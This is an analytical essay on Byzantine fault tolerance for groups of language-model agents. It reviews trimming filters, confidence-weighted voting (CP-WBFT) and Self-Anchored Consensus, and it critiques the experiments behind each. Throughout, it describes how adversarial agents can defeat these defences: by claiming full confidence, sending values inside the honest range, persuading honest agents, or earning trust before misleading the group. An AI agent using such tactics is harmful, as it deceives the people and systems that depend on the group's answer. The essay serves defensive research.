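With three or four Byzantine agents, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. Classical quorums can also depend on every honest vote, but this causes no problem when the honest nodes run fixed code, which always votes when the protocol calls for it. A language model has to judge whether the honest agents agree, without knowing which agents are honest. If eight agents propose 20 and three propose something else, the three could be Byzantine agents or honest ones that haven't switched to 20 yet. A single mistaken vote delays the group by only one round, since the agents vote again in the next, but an agent that stays suspicious can keep the group from stopping until the deadline.

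The instructions may have encouraged such hold-outs. One rule in the honest agents' prompt requires all agents to propose the same number, but the winning condition in the same prompt requires this only of the honest agents. An agent that took the rule literally would never vote to stop while a Byzantine agent disagreed. A separate voting prompt explains that Byzantine agents may never agree, so it is unclear how many timeouts the rule caused.

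The one-third bound explains none of the failures to agree, even with four Byzantine agents among twelve, where the standard theorem does not guarantee agreement. The theorem allows for equivocation, in which an agent sends different messages to different recipients, but the ETH team ruled this out. All agents therefore received the same list of numbers in every round, and a shared fixed rule would have given every honest agent the same number after one exchange, whether there was one Byzantine agent or four.

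No protocol can guarantee the game's validity condition against even one Byzantine agent. Suppose nine agents announce nine different numbers. Any of them could be the Byzantine agent, behaving as an honest agent with that starting number would, so whichever number the group picks may be one that no honest agent started with. At best, a group can ensure that its decision lies between the honest agents' lowest and highest starting numbers.

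Invalid consensus was still rare, but this is weak evidence of how well honest agents resist being steered. The ETH team told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement and counted a timeout as a win for them. These agents had no instruction to talk the group into a particular number, which is closer to what a persuasive attacker would want. The team acknowledges that it tested only one Byzantine strategy and one family of models.

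### Trimming a sorted list

*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) offers a classical remedy for disruptive numbers. It relaxes the problem to approximate agreement, in which honest nodes' final values must lie within a chosen small distance of one another, rather than be identical, and within the range of the honest starting values. This is enough for clocks and sensor readings.

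In every round, each node sends its current value to all the others and sorts the values it receives together with its own. It then applies the trimming filter, which discards the f lowest and the f highest values, and averages some of the remaining values to get its next value.

Take nine nodes, two of them Byzantine. The honest nodes hold 12, 15, 18, 20, 23, 27 and 30, and the Byzantine nodes send 0 and 50. The sorted list is

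0, 12, 15, 18, 20, 23, 27, 30, 50.

Trimming two values from each end leaves 15, 18, 20, 23 and 27. The filter removes two honest values along with the two Byzantine ones, and no node has to identify the Byzantine values.

Every surviving value must lie between 12 and 30, whatever the Byzantine nodes send. If a value above 30 survived, it would have to come from a Byzantine node, since no honest node holds such a value. The two highest values, which the filter removed, are at least as large, so they would have to come from Byzantine nodes too. That would require three Byzantine nodes, but there are only two. The same argument rules out values below 12.

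A Byzantine value inside the honest range can survive. If the Byzantine nodes send 19 and 21, both stay in the list. These values can't pull the result outside the honest range, but they might still keep the honest nodes' values apart, especially if the Byzantine nodes send different values to different nodes. The averaging rule therefore matters. Dolev and colleagues have each node average the lowest surviving value and every f-th value after it. Suppose the Byzantine nodes send 0 and 1 to one honest node, P, and 49 and 50 to another, Q.

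- P is left with 12, 15, 18, 20 and 23. It averages 12, 18 and 23 and gets 17.7.
- Q is left with 18, 20, 23, 27 and 30. It averages 18, 23 and 30 and gets 23.7.

The honest values were up to 18 apart, and P and Q are now 6 apart. This is the worst the Byzantine nodes can do. For nine nodes and two faults, Dolev and colleagues prove that the spread of honest values shrinks by a factor of at least three in each round, so it goes from 18 to 6, then to 2, then to less than 1. The proof works because the two lists can differ only in their Byzantine entries, so some surviving values appear in both. Here P and Q share 18, 20 and 23.

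With three Byzantine nodes among nine, which violates n ≥ 3f + 1, the values left after trimming at different honest nodes need not overlap. Suppose three honest nodes hold 12 and three hold 27. The Byzantine nodes send 0 to the first three and 50 to the others. A node at 12 sorts its list, trims three values from each end and is left with 12, 12 and 12. A node at 27 is left with 27, 27 and 27, so neither group ever changes its value. The surviving values still lie within the honest range, which requires only n > 2f. Agreement requires 3f + 1 because Byzantine nodes can equivocate.

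Dolev and colleagues also sketch, without formal proof, a property that seems useful for persuadable agents. Their algorithm's fault limit applies to the number of nodes that are faulty at any one time, so different nodes may be faulty at different times. A node that misbehaves for a while can rejoin by sending any value and averaging as usual. If one agent persuaded another to adopt an absurd number, the persuaded agent would therefore count against the limit only until it returned to the procedure.

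### Fifteen small models behind a filter

In June 2026, Anand (KTH, Sweden) and Pappas (University of Pennsylvania) applied this filter to language-model agents. Each group had fifteen honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model released in 2024, and the number of Byzantine agents varied. In each round, an agent saw the numbers from the previous round and answered with a new one. Agents gave no explanations and did not vote on when to stop, and the game ran for a fixed number of rounds.

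Anand and Pappas counted a game as a success if all honest agents held the same number at the end. They didn't check whether that number lay in the honest range, so a group that the Byzantine agents had persuaded to settle on 49 would also have counted. The bound doesn't rule out agreement with fewer than eight Byzantine agents. With eight, the group has 23 agents but needs 25. Without the filter, however, groups with only two or four Byzantine agents often failed to agree.

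The table shows the results at three settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. The filter removed as many values from each end of the range as there were Byzantine agents.

| Temperature | Byzantine agents | Consensus without filter | Consensus with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
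| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from only ten games. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, and three out of ten with anything from 11% to 60%. In three separate sets of ten games at the default temperature, the unfiltered group with two Byzantine agents succeeded 10%, 30% and 40% of the time. A single entry is therefore weak evidence, and the apparent effect of temperature is uncertain. The filter clearly helped, raising the number of successful games across the whole table from 17 to 59 out of 60. In a further test with 30 games per setting, filtered groups also succeeded about 100% of the time.

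Allowing more rounds didn't reliably help the unfiltered groups. With six or nine Byzantine agents, they succeeded in at most one game in ten, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With two, the success rate was 40% at 10 rounds, 70% at 20 and 20% at 30, which looks like noise.

In practice, a designer doesn't know how many Byzantine agents there are, so Anand and Pappas set the filter to remove six values from each end while the true number was zero, two or four. Filtered groups reached consensus in every game, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of games, respectively, without the filter.

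The filter raised consensus from 60% to 100% even when there were no Byzantine agents, and so no bad values to remove. Removing six values from each end leaves an agent in a group of fifteen with only two or three numbers from the middle of the list, where all agents see nearly the same thing. A small model can choose a common number much more easily from such a short list. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to come from simplifying the agents' input, and the experiment can't show how much comes from removing Byzantine values.

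The filter also kept working when Byzantine agents made up more than a third of the group. Anand and Pappas attribute this to a weak adversary, since their Byzantine agents aimed for the two ends of the scale, where the filter catches them. Another reason is that these agents, like those in the ETH game, sent the same number to everyone. Dolev and colleagues point out that if all honest nodes hold an identical list, they can agree exactly by applying the same function to it. Obtaining such a list normally requires a full Byzantine agreement protocol, but not when members can't send different numbers to different recipients.

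### When agents hear only their neighbours

Many agent systems don't connect every agent to every other. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, worked out which networks allow repeated trimming and averaging to succeed. Each node discards the f lowest and f highest values it receives from its neighbours, then averages the rest with its own value, all with equal weight.

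Trimming can keep a group divided even if every agent is honest. For example, a group might have two departments of ten agents, where each agent hears everyone in its own department but only two agents from the other. One department starts at 10, the other at 40, and f is 2. An agent in the first department receives nine 10s and two 40s. It removes the two highest values, both 40s, and the two lowest, which leaves seven 10s. The first department therefore stays at 10 forever, and the other stays at 40 for the same reason. The filter has to discard the two values from the other department because both could come from Byzantine agents.

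The condition found by Vaidya and colleagues rules out such standoffs. Set aside any group F of at most f nodes, which may be Byzantine. Divide the other nodes in any way into two camps, L and R, neither of them empty, and possibly a middle group C. Then one of two things must be true:

- some node in L hears from at least f + 1 nodes in C and R together, or
- some node in R hears from at least f + 1 nodes in C and L together.

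Among f + 1 outside agents, at least one is honest, and a camp can no longer dismiss them all. Vaidya and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient. It implies that n exceeds 3f and that, when f is above zero, every node has at least 2f + 1 incoming links. The two departments, with 20 agents and 11 incoming links per agent, meet both requirements but fail the full condition.

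Checking the condition means going through every possible division, which soon becomes impractical as the network grows. Anand and Pappas did this for one network and found that it tolerates four Byzantine agents but not five. Their agents mostly reached consensus with up to four and did worse with more. With four or fewer, the filter made little difference because the agents already did well without it.

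Anand and Pappas suggest that the network's own robustness left less for the filter to do. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their other result. Adding links can never break the condition, so for a given number of agents, a fully connected network is at least as robust as any other, yet the unfiltered agents did badly there. Agents with fewer neighbours may do better because they have fewer numbers to read, which would also fit the filter's success in groups without Byzantine agents. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

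Vaidya and colleagues cite earlier work on networks in which a faulty node must send the same data to all its neighbours. In these networks, nodes can compute a common function of their values despite f faulty nodes if the network's connectivity is at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is roughly the number of nodes one must remove to cut the network in two. For four Byzantine agents, 2f + 1 is 9, and a fully connected group of twelve, the size the ETH team used, has a connectivity of 11.

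### What the filter leaves to the model

The classical proofs assume an adversary that knows the algorithm and the current value of every honest node. Anand and Pappas didn't tell their Byzantine agents about the filter, and they gave each one a target near the top or bottom of the scale. An agent that aims for 49 has almost no influence when the filter removes high numbers. They concede that a more sophisticated adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

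Such an adversary could only slow down a group that used a fixed averaging rule, and the proofs bound the delay. Those proofs don't cover a prompted model, because the filter controls which numbers the model reads but not the number it writes. After reading 15, 18, 20, 23 and 27, it may answer 40. Fixed code could prevent this by rejecting any answer outside the range of the surviving values, which would restore the guarantee that honest numbers never leave the honest range.

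That check alone wouldn't make the agents converge. If half of them are at 10 and half at 20, and each half keeps switching to the other's number, every answer passes the check but the two groups never agree. Convergence requires a rule that shrinks the distance between the agents' numbers, such as the average used by Dolev and colleagues. But once code computes the average, the model contributes only a starting number to the negotiation.

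Anand and Pappas treat approximate agreement to within less than 1 as exact agreement, since their agents propose only integers. This is correct for integers, but the averaging rule produces fractions. Two honest nodes at 20.4 and 20.6 differ by only 0.2, but if they round, they end up at 20 and 21.

Ju and colleagues tried the same kind of filter with agents that exchange messages as well as numbers. When the filter trimmed a neighbour's number, it also removed that neighbour's message. It raised consensus from 32% to 47% against a prompted attacker, but only from 14% to 23% against their trained attacker. Consensus was 46% with neither an attacker nor a filter. The group of three honest agents and one attacker was within the bound, but the models chose the next position themselves rather than following an averaging rule.

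Persuasion creates a problem that even a fixed averaging rule can't solve. Suppose the numbers are estimates of something real, such as the cost of a project, and take the nine nodes from before with f = 2. The Byzantine agents send 49 and 50. They also convince the honest agent at 30 that its estimate is far too low, and it moves to 48. The sorted list is now

12, 15, 18, 20, 23, 27, 48, 49, 50.

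The filter removes 12, 15, 49 and 50 but keeps 48. The theorems still hold, because 48 is an honest agent's value and so lies within the range of honest values. The Byzantine agents widened that range by argument.

A designer can allow for this by trimming more values. If each Byzantine agent persuades at most k honest ones, removing f(1 + k) values from each end keeps the remaining values within the range of those held by unpersuaded honest agents. The filter worked well when Anand and Pappas made it remove six values from each end for two Byzantine agents, the right setting for k = 2. This is encouraging, but their agents exchanged only numbers, so none could persuade another with an explanation, and the experiment doesn't show how large k would be.

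Trimming also depends on having an order. Sorted numbers have a highest and a lowest value to remove, and any value between two honest values is an acceptable compromise. *Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks* (2016) describes how researchers extended approximate agreement from single numbers to vectors, or lists of numbers, where the honest range becomes a region of space. Arguments have no comparable geometry. If one agent blames a software failure on the database and another blames the network, there is no highest or lowest explanation to remove, and a position halfway between them may make no sense.

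Filters for worded answers therefore need a substitute for numerical order, such as the scores agents give one another's answers in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. For multiple-choice debates, Ju and colleagues used popularity instead, so each honest agent ignored the dissenting neighbour whose answer had the least support. This raised accuracy under their trained attack from 25% to 46%, still well below the 69% the agents reached without an attack. A rule like this would also filter out a lone agent with the right answer.

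## Votes weighted by the agents' stated confidence

A protocol can rank worded answers, which have no highest or lowest value to trim, if each one comes with a number. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), which gives more influence to agents that are more confident in their own answers. They report that it found right answers even when six of seven agents (85.7%) were malicious, whereas the one-third bound allows only two. They published the work at AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026.

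### How confidence becomes a decision

The simplest way to learn an agent's confidence is to ask for it. The prompt contains instructions to solve the problem, then write the answer and a confidence score from 0.00 to 1.00. It also describes each fifth of the scale, from "very uncertain" to "completely certain". Ordinary code then extracts the score from the reply.

The other way is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Zheng and colleagues take these lists from one layer, average them over the tokens of the answer, and compress the result from 4,096 numbers to 256. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, turns these into one value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on answers already marked right or wrong, so a high value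 means that the answer resembles earlier right ones. On maths questions, the best probes classified about 85% of answers correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and 84% for Llama-3-8B, the two small models in these tests. The true figures may be slightly lower, because the researchers also used the test questions to rank the probes and decide when to stop training.

A round has two steps. In the adoption step, each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. In the final count, the protocol averages the confidence of each answer's supporters, and the answer with the highest average wins. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

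Zheng and colleagues give an example with three agents. Two answer "1", with confidence 0.40 and 0.60, and one answers "2", with confidence 0.80. A simple majority would choose "1". CP-WBFT chooses "2" because the average confidence is 0.80 for "2" and 0.50 for "1".

The protocol does not add up the confidence behind each answer, although the word "weighted" might suggest that it does. Adding it up would choose 1 in this example, by 1.00 to 0.80. The table compares three ways of counting. Its second row is another case from the paper, a maths problem whose right answer is 6. The last row is a hypothetical variation on that case, in which one agent lies about its confidence.

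| Answers and confidence | Simple majority | Highest sum | Highest average (CP-WBFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents: 1 (0.40 and 0.60); one agent: 2 (0.80) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Six agents: 18 (0.005 each); one agent: 6 (0.656) | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Six agents: 6 (0.90 each); one agent: 18 (1.00) | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Averaging lets one well-informed agent overrule many hesitant ones. It gives the same power to an agent that is wrong but very confident, or falsely claims to be confident.

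### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Before designing the protocol, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot experiment without confidence scores. They compared language-model agents with "traditional" agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly. The traditional agents seem never to have changed their answers, since their accuracy was the same before and after they exchanged messages.

Both kinds of agent worked in groups of seven on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The researchers connected the agents in a chain, a tree, a star, layers, a random network or a fully connected network. In some star groups a malicious agent was at the hub, and in others the malicious agents were only at the outer points.

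The scripted groups decided every question correctly with two malicious agents, or three in the fully connected network, and failed completely with more. A majority vote over fixed answers would fail in the same way once four of the seven were wrong. With six malicious agents, the language-model groups still decided 70–90% of the maths questions and 10–90% of the safety questions correctly, depending on the network. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are more reliable than traditional ones and often exceed the classical bound.

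However, the two kinds of group faced different malicious agents. The scripted ones always gave wrong answers. In the language-model groups, the "malicious" agents were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak model, while the one honest agent used the stronger GPT-4o-mini. According to the prompts listed in the paper's appendix, every agent was told to be a helpful assistant and none was told to lie. The appendix's "attack strategies" specify only where the weaker models are placed in the network.

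The maths scores confirm that these agents were not trying to fail. In the groups with the lowest starting accuracy (62.86%), the seven agents gave 44 right answers out of 70 before any exchange. The honest agent gave at most ten of these, so the "malicious" agents gave at least 34 right answers out of 60. All seven agents were honest in the classical sense, but six were prone to epistemic faults. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* also uses GPT-3.5-turbo in this way. It calls such agents "weak honest" but still counts them as faulty.

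### Why the one-third theorem still holds

In the generals' problem, only the commander knows the order he gave. A lieutenant can't deduce it, so he depends on messages that traitors may have altered. With a maths problem, every agent receives the whole question. If every honest agent could solve it with certainty, they could all ignore their neighbours and give the same right answer, however many agents were Byzantine. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns values that nodes can learn only from one another.

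The agents in the pilot could solve some of the questions alone, and their messages helped with others. When a task has no answer to work out, as in the number game of *Can AI Agents Agree?*, the agents have no independent solution to rely on. In that game, one Byzantine agent among nine was enough to make agreement rare.

The theorem also describes the worst case, in which faults are arranged to split or mislead the group. A weak model that answers as well as it can may make many mistakes, but nobody has arranged them to do this. A group that survives six such agents therefore hasn't been shown to survive six Byzantine ones.

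The scores show how far the experiment is from the classical setting. In the star with GPT-4o-mini at the hub, 94% of all final answers to the safety questions were right, including those of the six "malicious" agents. If those six had always answered wrongly, at most one seventh of the answers, or 14%, could have been right. Most of the reported improvement came from supposed attackers that corrected themselves.

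Finally, a classical guarantee covers every run, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured how often the groups were right. A group that decides nine questions out of ten correctly scores well but does not meet such a guarantee. Even groups without language models can score well when more than a third of their agents are faulty. With three faulty agents out of seven, the scripted agents decided every question correctly in the fully connected network, because four fixed right answers outvote three wrong ones.

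The later tests of CP-WBFT didn't require the agents to agree either. In the test that used the probe in a star with a "malicious" hub, only two of the seven agents ended up with the right answer. Zheng and colleagues still counted the group as 100% correct because the right answer had the highest average confidence. An honest agent at an outer point of the star could reach only the hub, so the final count needed a person or program that could see all seven answers. If the group trusts that person or program to collect the votes and announce the result, it no longer has the problem that Byzantine agreement protocols solve.

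According to the overview figure in the published paper, however, there can be far more than n/3 Byzantine nodes. This is a fair summary only if "Byzantine" means "likely to make mistakes".

### Evidence that agents are sceptical

The pilot also provided evidence that language-model agents do not believe everything they read. Zheng and colleagues observed that the agents were sceptical of false messages, and accuracy rose after the exchange in all fourteen combinations of task and network.

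The safety questions provide the best evidence, because most agents started out wrong. In the fully connected network, 19 of 70 answers were right before the exchange and 52 were right after it. If the agents had followed the majority, the number of right answers should have fallen. At least 42 of the final right answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo, since the honest agent could supply only ten. Even this weak model often moved towards a right answer that only a minority had given.

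This result matters for estimates of k, the number of honest agents that one Byzantine agent persuades. A designer who assumed that every false message persuades other agents would set k too high for groups whose members make ordinary mistakes. The result also fits Abedini and colleagues' finding that some models rarely gave up a right answer.

The pilot provides less evidence about deliberate persuasion, because its false messages were a weak model's mistakes, not messages designed to persuade. On the safety questions, many were probably refusals, which give a neighbouring agent little argument to accept.

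As in the debates, a change in total accuracy doesn't show how many agents gave up a right answer. The agents that improved did so because they read their neighbours' answers, so they were open to influence, though in these groups the influence mostly led towards right answers.

CP-WBFT makes little use of this scepticism. In its adoption step, an agent switches to a neighbour's answer because the neighbour has higher confidence, without having to judge the reasoning. The agents that did well in the pilot had read the answers and decided for themselves.

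### Ten chosen questions per task

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticises Zheng and colleagues for testing on ten hand-picked GSM8K problems. Their paper confirms this number and also reports using ten XSTest questions and, in additional tests, ten questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For each task, the probe tests used another set of ten. In every case, the researchers chose questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong.

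With only ten questions, chance could have a large effect on the results, and reusing the same questions in seven networks doesn't make seven independent tests. The way the researchers chose the questions is a bigger problem, because a protocol that favours the more confident agent will do well if the questions guarantee that one agent knows the answer and the others don't. The test doesn't show how often the protocol would harm a group on ordinary questions, where the stronger model is sometimes wrong and the weaker one right.

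The version in which agents state their confidence used the same questions and models as the pilot, so the two can be compared. The table shows the share of questions each group decided correctly.

| Network | Maths, pilot | Maths, stated confidence | Safety, pilot | Safety, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 70% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Tree | 70% | 100% | 30% | 20% |
| Fully connected | 90% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
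| Random | 80% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Layered | 70% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Star, weak model at hub | 80% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Star, GPT-4o-mini at hub | 90% | 100% | 90% | 30% |

Weighting votes by stated confidence raised the average maths score across the networks from 79% to 96% but lowered the average safety score from 50% to 29%. The prompts also differed, so the weights may not explain the whole change. Still, in three of the networks where unweighted discussion had worked well on the safety questions, the weighted protocol did much worse.

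The safety prompt also defines confidence differently, as how sure the model is that it should answer, so an agent that considers a question dangerous gives a low number. On a dangerous question, one agent willing to help at 0.9 would outvote six that refused at 0.1 each. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because all ten questions were harmless. With harmless questions, the scale should have favoured the right answers, which makes the low scores more surprising.

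The probe version did far better, deciding every question correctly in every network on all three tasks. But the starting accuracy was exactly one in seven each time, which means the stronger model was right on all ten questions and the six copies of the weaker model were wrong on all ten. In the published example, the six copies gave the same wrong answer with the same confidence, 0.005.

Six identical answers have the same average confidence as one, so the final count effectively compared two answers, one from each model, and the number of "malicious" agents made no difference. When Zheng and colleagues increased the group to fifteen, with fourteen weak agents, the probe version again scored 100%. It would have done the same with a thousand copies of the weak agent, and they could then have reported a tolerance of 99.9% instead of 85.7%.

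The perfect scores also depend on how well the probe ranks answers. For the best maths probes, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. At that rate, the probability of ten correct rankings in a row is about 43%, so a perfect score isn't surprising. On CommonsenseQA the rate was about 70%, which lowers the probability to about 3%. This estimate is crude, because it treats the questions as random and because each model had its own probe, but it suggests that the choice of questions contributed to the result.

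### What a weight is worth if its owner sets it

A Byzantine agent can report a confidence of 1.00 regardless of how confident it is. In the last row of the first table, six honest agents give the right answer with confidence 0.90 and one Byzantine agent gives a wrong answer with confidence 1.00. In a fully connected group, all six honest agents switch to the wrong answer in the adoption step. Even if the protocol skipped that step, the wrong answer would win the final count because its average confidence is higher.

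Adding honest agents wouldn't help, because a hundred agents at 0.90 still average 0.90. They can resist only by also stating 1.00, and the tie then goes to the answer with more supporters. In the worst case, the version with stated confidence therefore tolerates no Byzantine agents. A simple majority vote among the same seven agents would tolerate three, provided the other four were right. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* confirmed this weakness of stated confidence in experiments, where accuracy collapsed when an adversary claimed full confidence.

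Summing the agents' stated confidence would limit the damage from agents that lie about theirs, since each liar can add at most 1.00 to an answer's total. If every honest agent is right and has confidence c, the right answer wins as long as liars make up less than c/(1 + c) of the group, which is 47% for c = 0.9 and 37.5% for c = 0.6. This limit never exceeds one half, so summing confidence tolerates no more liars than a simple majority vote does.

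Weights can help a great deal when the attackers don't choose them. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), which concerns networks of vehicles, combines reports by means of a weighted median. The receiver sorts the reported values and adds up the reporters' credibility until it reaches half the total. The paper proves that the result stays within the range of the honest values if the attackers hold less than half of the total credibility. If each honest reporter has credibility c_h and each attacker c_a, the attackers' share of the group must stay below

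c_h / (c_h + c_a).

Six attackers among seven reporters would be tolerable if the honest one had more than six times the credibility of each attacker. This is consistent with the one-third theorem because the limit here is on the attackers' total weight rather than their number, and different receivers don't have to agree. The weights are hard to set, however. In the vehicle system, reporters lose credibility when they deviate from a consensus that is still honest. A patient attacker can exploit this by building up credibility first, as in the experiment by Abedini and colleagues, where an agent earned trust on the warm-up questions and then misled the group.

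The probe version of CP-WBFT prevents an agent from gaining weight by just stating a high confidence, but only if someone other than the agent's owner runs the probe, because an owner who runs both the model and the probe can report any value. Someone trustworthy would need access to every model's internal states, which is possible when one company hosts all the agents but not when each participant hosts its own. That company could also control the agents' prompts and count their votes, so it would have less need for a Byzantine protocol.

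A trusted operator would still need to know that the probe works on lies. Zheng and colleagues trained it on models that were trying to answer correctly. They didn't test whether it gives low scores to a model told to deceive, or whether an attacker can defeat it by selecting answers it scores highly.

The probe also hasn't been tested on persuaded agents. It was trained on answers that models gave before reading anyone else's arguments. If the agents debate before they vote, an honest agent may come to accept a false answer, and its internal states may then look much like those behind a correct one. The probe might detect the difference, but the published accuracy figures don't show that it would.

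Some evidence suggests that controlling the confidence score isn't enough. Ju and colleagues tested an adaptation of CP-WBFT in which agents couldn't state their own confidence. Against an attacker the researchers had trained, it raised debate accuracy only from 25% to 32%, compared with 69% with no attack or defence.

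## Each agent scores its neighbours' answers for itself

In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent uses its own language model to score the answers it receives, and it discards the lowest-scoring ones before revising its own. Agents don't ask each other for confidence ratings, so a Byzantine agent gains nothing by overstating its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues published the protocol in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* in May 2026 and later revised it. SAC is a trimming filter like Anand and Pappas's, which removed the highest and lowest numbers, but it works on answers written in words.

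### One round among seven agents

Every agent first answers the question alone. The agents then go through a fixed number of rounds, T, each with four steps:

1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer, and its own, between 0 (clearly wrong) and 1 (clearly right).
3. It looks at the neighbours whose answers scored below its own and drops the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are no more than F.
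4. Its model reads the question, its current answer and the remaining answers with their scores, highest first, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer answers with higher scores but to keep its own if it believes that is correct.

The designer sets F, the number of unreliable neighbours that each agent should be able to withstand.

In this example, seven fully connected agents with F = 3 solve a maths problem whose right answer is 12. Four agents are reliable, two are honest but run on a weak model, and one is an adversary. The table gives invented scores from two of the seven agents.

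| Agent | Answer | Score from agent 1 | Score from agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reliable) | 12 | 0.8 (own) | 0.6 |
| 2 (reliable) | 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 (reliable) | 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 (reliable) | 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 (honest, weak) | 18 | 0.5, dropped | 0.4 (own) |
| 6 (honest, weak) | 20 | 0.3, dropped | 0.3, dropped |
| 7 (adversary) | 40 | 0.1, dropped | 0.5 |

Agent 1 drops the three answers it scored below its own. The other three are all 12, the same as its own, so it will almost certainly keep its answer. Agent 5 gave its own answer, 18, a low score. It scored only agent 6's answer lower, so it drops that one and keeps the rest, including the adversary's 40. Its prompt lists 12 four times with a score of 0.6, followed by 40 with a score of 0.5, so it will probably switch to 12.

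SAC has no leader and no final vote. After the last round, each agent holds its own answer, which may differ from the others', so the protocol does not guarantee agreement. For the group answers in the paper, the researchers worked out the majority themselves.

The scoring prompt warns the model that some answers may be malicious. It also tells the model to solve the problem step by step but reply with a single number. A model that reasons privately before replying can do both. An older model such as GPT-3.5-turbo has nowhere to write its working, so it has to guess the score more or less directly. The code takes the first number in the reply and limits it to between 0 and 1, so if a model ignored the instruction and began with "Step 1", the code would record a perfect score.

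The paper counts n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents over T rounds, with one call per agent for the first answer, then one for scoring and one for revising in every round. Seven agents and six rounds need 7 × 13 = 91 calls, compared with seven for a majority vote over first answers. The formula is correct only if each agent scores all the answers in one call, but the printed prompt handles one answer at a time. If each agent ran it separately for every neighbour and for itself, a fully connected group of seven would need 343 calls over six rounds.

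### Local fault limits and robust networks

In the F-local model, each non-Byzantine agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours. A large network can therefore contain many more than F Byzantine agents, as long as they are spread out. In a fully connected group, every agent is a neighbour of every other, so the whole group can contain at most F Byzantine agents.

SAC's Byzantine set also includes honest agents that give wrong answers, so F has to cover ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. In the tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, about 44% of all first answers were wrong, an average of 3.1 agents out of seven. That is slightly more than the F = 3 that the researchers had set. They treated the stronger model as reliable and the weaker one as faulty throughout, but by their own definition a strong agent that gets a question wrong is faulty too. The number of faulty agents must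 therefore have exceeded F on many questions.

The second condition concerns the network. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two departments described earlier fail this test for r = 3 because each member hears from only two people in the other department. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that in a sufficiently robust network, new information reaches at least one of any two such groups, which prevents a standoff like the one between the departments.

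Both definitions come from *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), which studies how nodes in a network can agree on a number. In its filter, each node keeps its own value and removes up to F values above it and up to F below it. SAC also uses an agent's own value as the reference point, which is why its name includes "self-anchored". It trims only from the low end, since a high score is supposed to be good.

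### What the score guarantee covers

SAC requires the network to be (F + 1)-robust. The paper claims that, under this condition, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from any reliable agent. The receiving agent's own model assigns all these scores.

The claim is correct for a reliable receiver. Suppose such an agent kept an answer that it scored below the answers of all reliable agents, including its own. The filter could have dropped this answer, and didn't only because F other neighbours' answers scored as low or lower. Those F neighbours must be Byzantine too, so with the sender the agent has F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, one more than the F-local model allows.

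This argument holds in any network. Robustness separately guarantees that every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer is left to read after filtering. The argument also holds if a Byzantine agent sends different answers to different neighbours, because each neighbour scores the answer it received.

The paper extends the guarantee to unreliable honest agents, but it doesn't hold for them. Agent 5 in the table is a counterexample. It kept the adversary's 40, which it scored 0.5, although it had given every reliable agent 0.6. The proof for reliable agents assumes that the receiver's own answer is one of the reliable ones, so any answer that scores below all of those also scores below the receiver's own and can be dropped. An unreliable agent may score its own answer so low that the filter removes hardly anything. It may also have more than F Byzantine neighbours, because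 the F-local model places no limit on the neighbours of agents inside the Byzantine set. This does little harm in the example because the right answers still rank first. But the researchers want SAC to improve the answers of weak agents, and the proof doesn't cover those agents.

A further claim is that the reliable agents remain connected to one another after filtering. The (F + 1)-robustness condition ensures only that some agent can still reach all the others through the remaining links, and both that agent and the agents along the way may be Byzantine. Take four reliable agents and three Byzantine ones, fully connected, with F = 3. If each reliable agent gives itself 0.9, the Byzantine agents 0.8 and the other reliable agents 0.6, it drops all three reliable neighbours and listens only to the Byzantine ones, even though every answer it keeps satisfies the score guarantee.

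LeBlanc and colleagues need stronger conditions because they prove more, namely that honest nodes' numbers converge to a common value within the range of the honest starting values. If Byzantine nodes can equivocate, this happens exactly when the network without its Byzantine nodes is (F + 1)-robust. A designer doesn't know which nodes are Byzantine, but making the whole network (2F + 1)-robust is enough, since removing up to F neighbours from every node lowers robustness by at most F. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) also uses this sufficient condition.

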